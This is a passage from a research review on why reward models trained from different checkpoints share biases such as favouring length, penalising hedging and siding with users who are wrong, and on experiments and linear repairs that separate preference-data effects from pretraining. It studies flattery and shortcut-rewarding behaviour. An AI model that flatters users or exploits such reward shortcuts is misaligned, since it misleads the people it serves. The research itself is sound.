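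The way a test presents an answer can also change the result. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on a test of moral judgement with one template and between 0.69 and 0.79 with another. A measure of stereotyping changed sign for two of the five, including ArmoRM. The agency and communion results are less likely to depend on presentation because they hold across 54 wordings, but all 54 call for a one-word answer.

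Questions with known answers would test more directly whether reward models from different families share errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses such questions on three reward models trained with the same pipeline, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and two on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The questions come from benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics, so a high score for a wrong answer is clearly a mistake. If only the Llama-based model makes a mistake, the cause is probably its checkpoint, but a mistake that all three make could still come from their shared preference data.

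## Preference data as a rival explanation for shared failures

The simplest rival explanation is that shared failures come from the preference data rather than from pretraining. If people picked the longer answer in most training pairs, every reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, whichever checkpoint it started from. Models trained on the same pairs then learn the same shortcut, and combining them does not remove it. When reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint fail in the same way, the preference data could therefore explain the failure as well as features inherited from pretraining could.

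The explanations differ in what should happen to a shared failure when an experimenter changes only one part of training. The last column of the table covers a combined explanation, in which the data make a shortcut predictive and the checkpoint makes it easy to use.

| What changes | Checkpoint alone | Preference data alone | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Failure stays | Failure stays | Failure stays |
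| Pretraining seed | Failure changes, unless every seed learns the feature equally well | Failure stays | Failure changes, unless every seed learns the feature equally well |
| Base model family | Failure changes, unless every family makes the feature easy to use | Failure stays | Failure changes, unless every family makes the feature easy to use |
| Preference dataset | Failure stays | Failure changes, unless the new data favour the same shortcut | Failure changes, unless the new data favour the same shortcut |

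A reward model with a new, randomly initialized head has no consistent preferences until it trains on preference data, so the checkpoint alone is unlikely to cause a shared failure. The more plausible causes are the data alone or the data together with the checkpoint. Changing the dataset can't distinguish these explanations, because the failure should change under either one. Changing the checkpoint can distinguish them only if the new checkpoint makes the shortcut behind the failure harder to use.

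### New data on the same base model

Preference data can reverse what a reward model rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that the open-source project OpenAssistant had built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 435 million parameters. One was trained on three datasets of summaries, web answers and instructions. The other was trained on the same three plus HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

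GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features, and the researchers used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the reward. Harmless answers scored 0.85 points lower than harmful answers whose other features were the same in the model trained without HH-RLHF, and 2.09 points higher in the model trained with it. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first model and 0.81 in the second.

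The extra data raised agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Many of the labels on the other 26% are doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Some apparent shared failures may therefore be labelling errors. GPT-4 Turbo and DeBERTa could also share a mistake, and only new human judgements of those pairs would show which is the case.

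### What reward models memorise

A reward model can learn a general rule from its training pairs, or it can learn individual pairs that break the rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by calculating, for each pair,

counterfactual memorisation = P(human choice | pair in the training data) − P(human choice | pair held out)

where P is the average probability that the reward models give to the answer the person chose. If it is 0.9 for models that trained on the pair and 0.3 for models that did not, the memorisation score is 0.6. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 scores only 0.05, because the models would have ranked it correctly anyway. A pair with 0.2 and 0.15 gets the same score, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

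Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned 25 times on different parts of each dataset. Each preference pair was used to train 20 of the models and held out from the other five. All of a person's pairs were either in a model's training data or held out together, so a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

In PRISM, about 1,400 people compared answers, and the answers to their opening messages came from 21 language models. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people compared answers that all came from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers labelled each answer for 84 features, added the datasets' information about the people and the language models, and trained a small network to predict the scores from these properties.

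In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of language models that people generally liked. When someone rejected an answer from one of these language models, the reward models did moderately worse on the pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they had not. Reward models cannot learn this shortcut from Community Alignment, because one language model wrote all its answers. They apparently memorised preferences typical of people from a second round of recruitment, which targeted people with less education. Both cases started from the same checkpoint, so the dataset determined which of these shortcuts was available.

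Reward models readily generalised to unseen pairs in which people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but mostly had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the shorter or simpler one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very brief preferred answer, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised to preferred answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise preferred refusals.

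Memorisation can make counterexamples less useful. In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, enough counterexamples stopped a model from using a shortcut. But a large network can instead memorise each exception, which raises its accuracy on the training pairs, and keep applying the shortcut to new answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes to study memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass, and developers who stop there should see less memorisation. A smaller set of runs with Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results, but both models belong to the same family, so the experiment can't show whether reward models trained from a checkpoint in another family would rely less on length. The analysis also finds associations between features and errors without establishing that the features cause the errors.

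### Biases in the data and in the trained models

If the data alone cause a bias, a stronger imbalance in the training pairs should generally produce a stronger bias in the reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the imbalance with the bias for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four released reward models, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

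For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that both sides of the comparison had been rewritten by GPT-4o. Three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those required expert knowledge.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the structured version in 89.5%, about as often as people did. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

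In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These imbalances don't match the sizes of the models' biases. The models chose jargon much more often than people did but structure no more often, even though the data favoured structure more strongly.

The reward models' preference for longer answers is even harder to explain by a simple imbalance in the data. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the Skywork sample as among the researchers' own raters, who mostly preferred the shorter version. Something else must have caused the preference, which could be the checkpoint or a combination of features in the data that comparing one feature at a time misses. The Skywork labels and the later judgements also came from different people.

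Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the biases with new data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models further. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature lowered the preference for vagueness by 30 points, for jargon by 26 and for length by 15. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement with people fell clearly for vagueness and jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, which is within the margin of error, and rose slightly for structure and flattery.

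A small amount of targeted data can weaken a bias without a new checkpoint. This doesn't show that preference data caused the bias, because pairs that penalise jargon will lower the reward for jargon whatever caused the preference for it. The published results also average over the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, so they can't show whether one family was more biased or easier to correct.

### Five reward models with different bases

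*One Bias After Another* reports results for each reward model separately. It covers the three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline, one model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an OpenAssistant model from 2023.

To test the effect of length, the researchers measured how often a reward model scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones, then repeated the test with the correct answers rewritten to be nearly three times as long. To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer and measured the loss of accuracy. To test flattery, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right.

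| Reward model and base | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Loss from hedging | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa-v3-large | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |

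All five models penalised hedging, often favoured answers that agreed with a user who was wrong, and scored the same answer differently depending on its position in a list of options. They differed on length. The OpenAssistant model rewarded long answers so strongly that it looked accurate on problems where it had otherwise been guessing. The four newer models penalised long answers, and the researchers suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

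The Skywork model built on Llama resembles the two Skywork models built on Qwen more than it resembles Ai2's model, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. Long answers reduced the accuracy of the three Skywork models by between 7.5 and 13.9 points, and that of Ai2's model by 25 points. The Skywork models favored agreement with a mistaken user in 24% to 43% of cases, compared with 58% for Ai2's. For these two biases, the training pipeline seems to matter more than the base family. However, the comparison covers only four models, and the pipelines may differ in their settings as well as their data.

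A test of writing style also gives little sign of inheritance. To measure how typical an answer is of a particular language model, the researchers took the log probability per byte that the model assigns to the answer and subtracted the median for nine other models. They then correlated this measure with the reward across 4,800 answers.

All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.18 to 0.37, though none was built on it. If reward models favoured the style of their own base, those built on Llama should prefer Llama's style and those built on Qwen3 should prefer Qwen3's. The reward model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

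The researchers suspect that reward models learn to recognise the language models that wrote much of their preference data. That cannot be the whole reason, because the OpenAssistant model is older than Qwen2.5 and its correlation with Qwen2.5 was still its highest. Answers typical of Qwen2.5 may be better, or they may have features that many preference datasets reward. In other work, cited in *One Bias After Another*, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own base family slightly higher on average.

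### What a linear repair shows

Some of these biases disappear after a small change to the network's activations. The researchers took the state h that the network passes to its reward head and averaged it over answers with some property, such as verbosity, and over answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every answer's state:

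h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the head is linear with weights w, the new reward is

r′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

which is the reward the original network would give if the head had no weight along p. The repair therefore amounts to editing the head.

Removing the hedging direction reduced the loss of accuracy from hedging to less than two points in every model. Removing the length direction raised Ai2's accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and hardly changed its accuracy on short ones. Removing the position direction reduced position bias in some models but not others. Removing all three directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point.

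The repair did not work well for flattery. On academic questions, Ai2's model sided with users who were wrong 36% of the time, down from 50%. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it accepted the suggestion only 37% of the time, down from 83%. The direction for agreeing with users apparently also carries useful information. The researchers also class the preference for certain writing styles as too complex for a linear repair.

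A successful repair shows that the head relies on a direction associated with the bias, but not when the network acquired that direction. Pretraining may have created the direction and preference training may have trained the head to use it, or preference training may have done both. In the worked example with length and quality, removing the head's weight on length corrects the mistake, although the mistake depended on both the checkpoint and the data. The repair would work just as well on a length feature that first appeared during fine-tuning.

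If a linear repair doesn't fix a failure, that also doesn't show whether the failure came from the pretrained checkpoint or the preference data. A tendency to agree with users, for example, could resist the repair because it consists of several overlapping features, and a reward model could inherit those features from the checkpoint or learn them from preference data.

Running the same probe on the checkpoint before reward training would be more informative. If the direction already separates long answers from short ones in that checkpoint, the feature is inherited, though the head's use of it would still have come from the preference data.

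### How a failure can need both

The worked example shows how the two causes combine. For heads that start at zero, the table gives the score of a longer, worse answer minus the score of a shorter, better one, so a positive number means the reward model wrongly scored the worse answer higher.

| Checkpoint | Better answer is always longer | Better answer is sometimes shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Represents length at the larger scale | 0.6 | −1 |
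| Represents quality at the larger scale | −0.6 | −1 |

Only one of the four combinations fails, so the failure can't be divided into fixed shares for each cause. Switching checkpoints changes the margin by 1.2 points with the biased data but has no effect with the more balanced data. An experimenter who used only the more balanced dataset would conclude that the checkpoint didn't matter.

Similarly, in experiments with planted features, the share of counterexamples a model needed to avoid a shortcut varied with how easily the model could extract that shortcut. The agency and communion gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also depended on both the base model and the data, since it appeared when the preference data were identical and shrank when there were enough of them.

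In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a preference pair teaches a shortcut depends on the model as well as on the pair. Their method changes superficial features of the preferred answer, such as formatting, and gives the pair less weight in training if the reward margin moves a lot. With ordinary training, Qwen3 4B reached 69.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. Calculating the weights once before training lowered accuracy to 66.4%, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%.

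This only partly supports the combined explanation. Before training, the reward model has not learned which answers to prefer, so an early measurement may be uninformative for any checkpoint. The experiments show that a pair's effect changes during training, but they used only Qwen3 models and don't show that the effect differs between checkpoints.

### Failures common to every checkpoint

The pretrain ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues still favoured longer summaries and replies with lists, and all five reward models in the table above penalised hedging. A failure that persists across checkpoints may come from the preference data, but it would also persist if every kind of pretraining made the shortcut easy to use.

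If every available checkpoint represents length at a larger scale than quality, only the top row of the two-by-two table exists in practice. With the biased data, each new checkpoint then leads to the same mistake, as it would if the checkpoint had no influence. In the earlier division of the error, both effects are part of g.

Retraining the reward models on balanced preference data would not show whether a shared failure comes from the data alone or also from the pretrained checkpoint. The failure would probably disappear, which would show that it depended on the biased data, but it might also have depended on a feature that the checkpoint made easy to use.

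A better experiment would plant two shortcuts in the preference data that predict the label equally well, one that is easy to extract from every checkpoint and one that is hard. If only the data matter, reward models should rely on both equally. If they rely more on the easy one, the network must also contribute. Some of its effect could come from the architecture, because Hermann and colleagues found a bias towards more available features in networks without any pretraining. Repeating the experiment with networks trained from scratch would help estimate the architecture's effect.

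Researchers could also alter a checkpoint so that length becomes hard to extract, then train a reward model on the original, biased pairs. If the preference for length disappeared, the failure must have depended on the length feature inherited from the checkpoint. They would also have to check accuracy on pairs of equally long answers, since the alteration might have damaged the features the reward model uses to judge quality.
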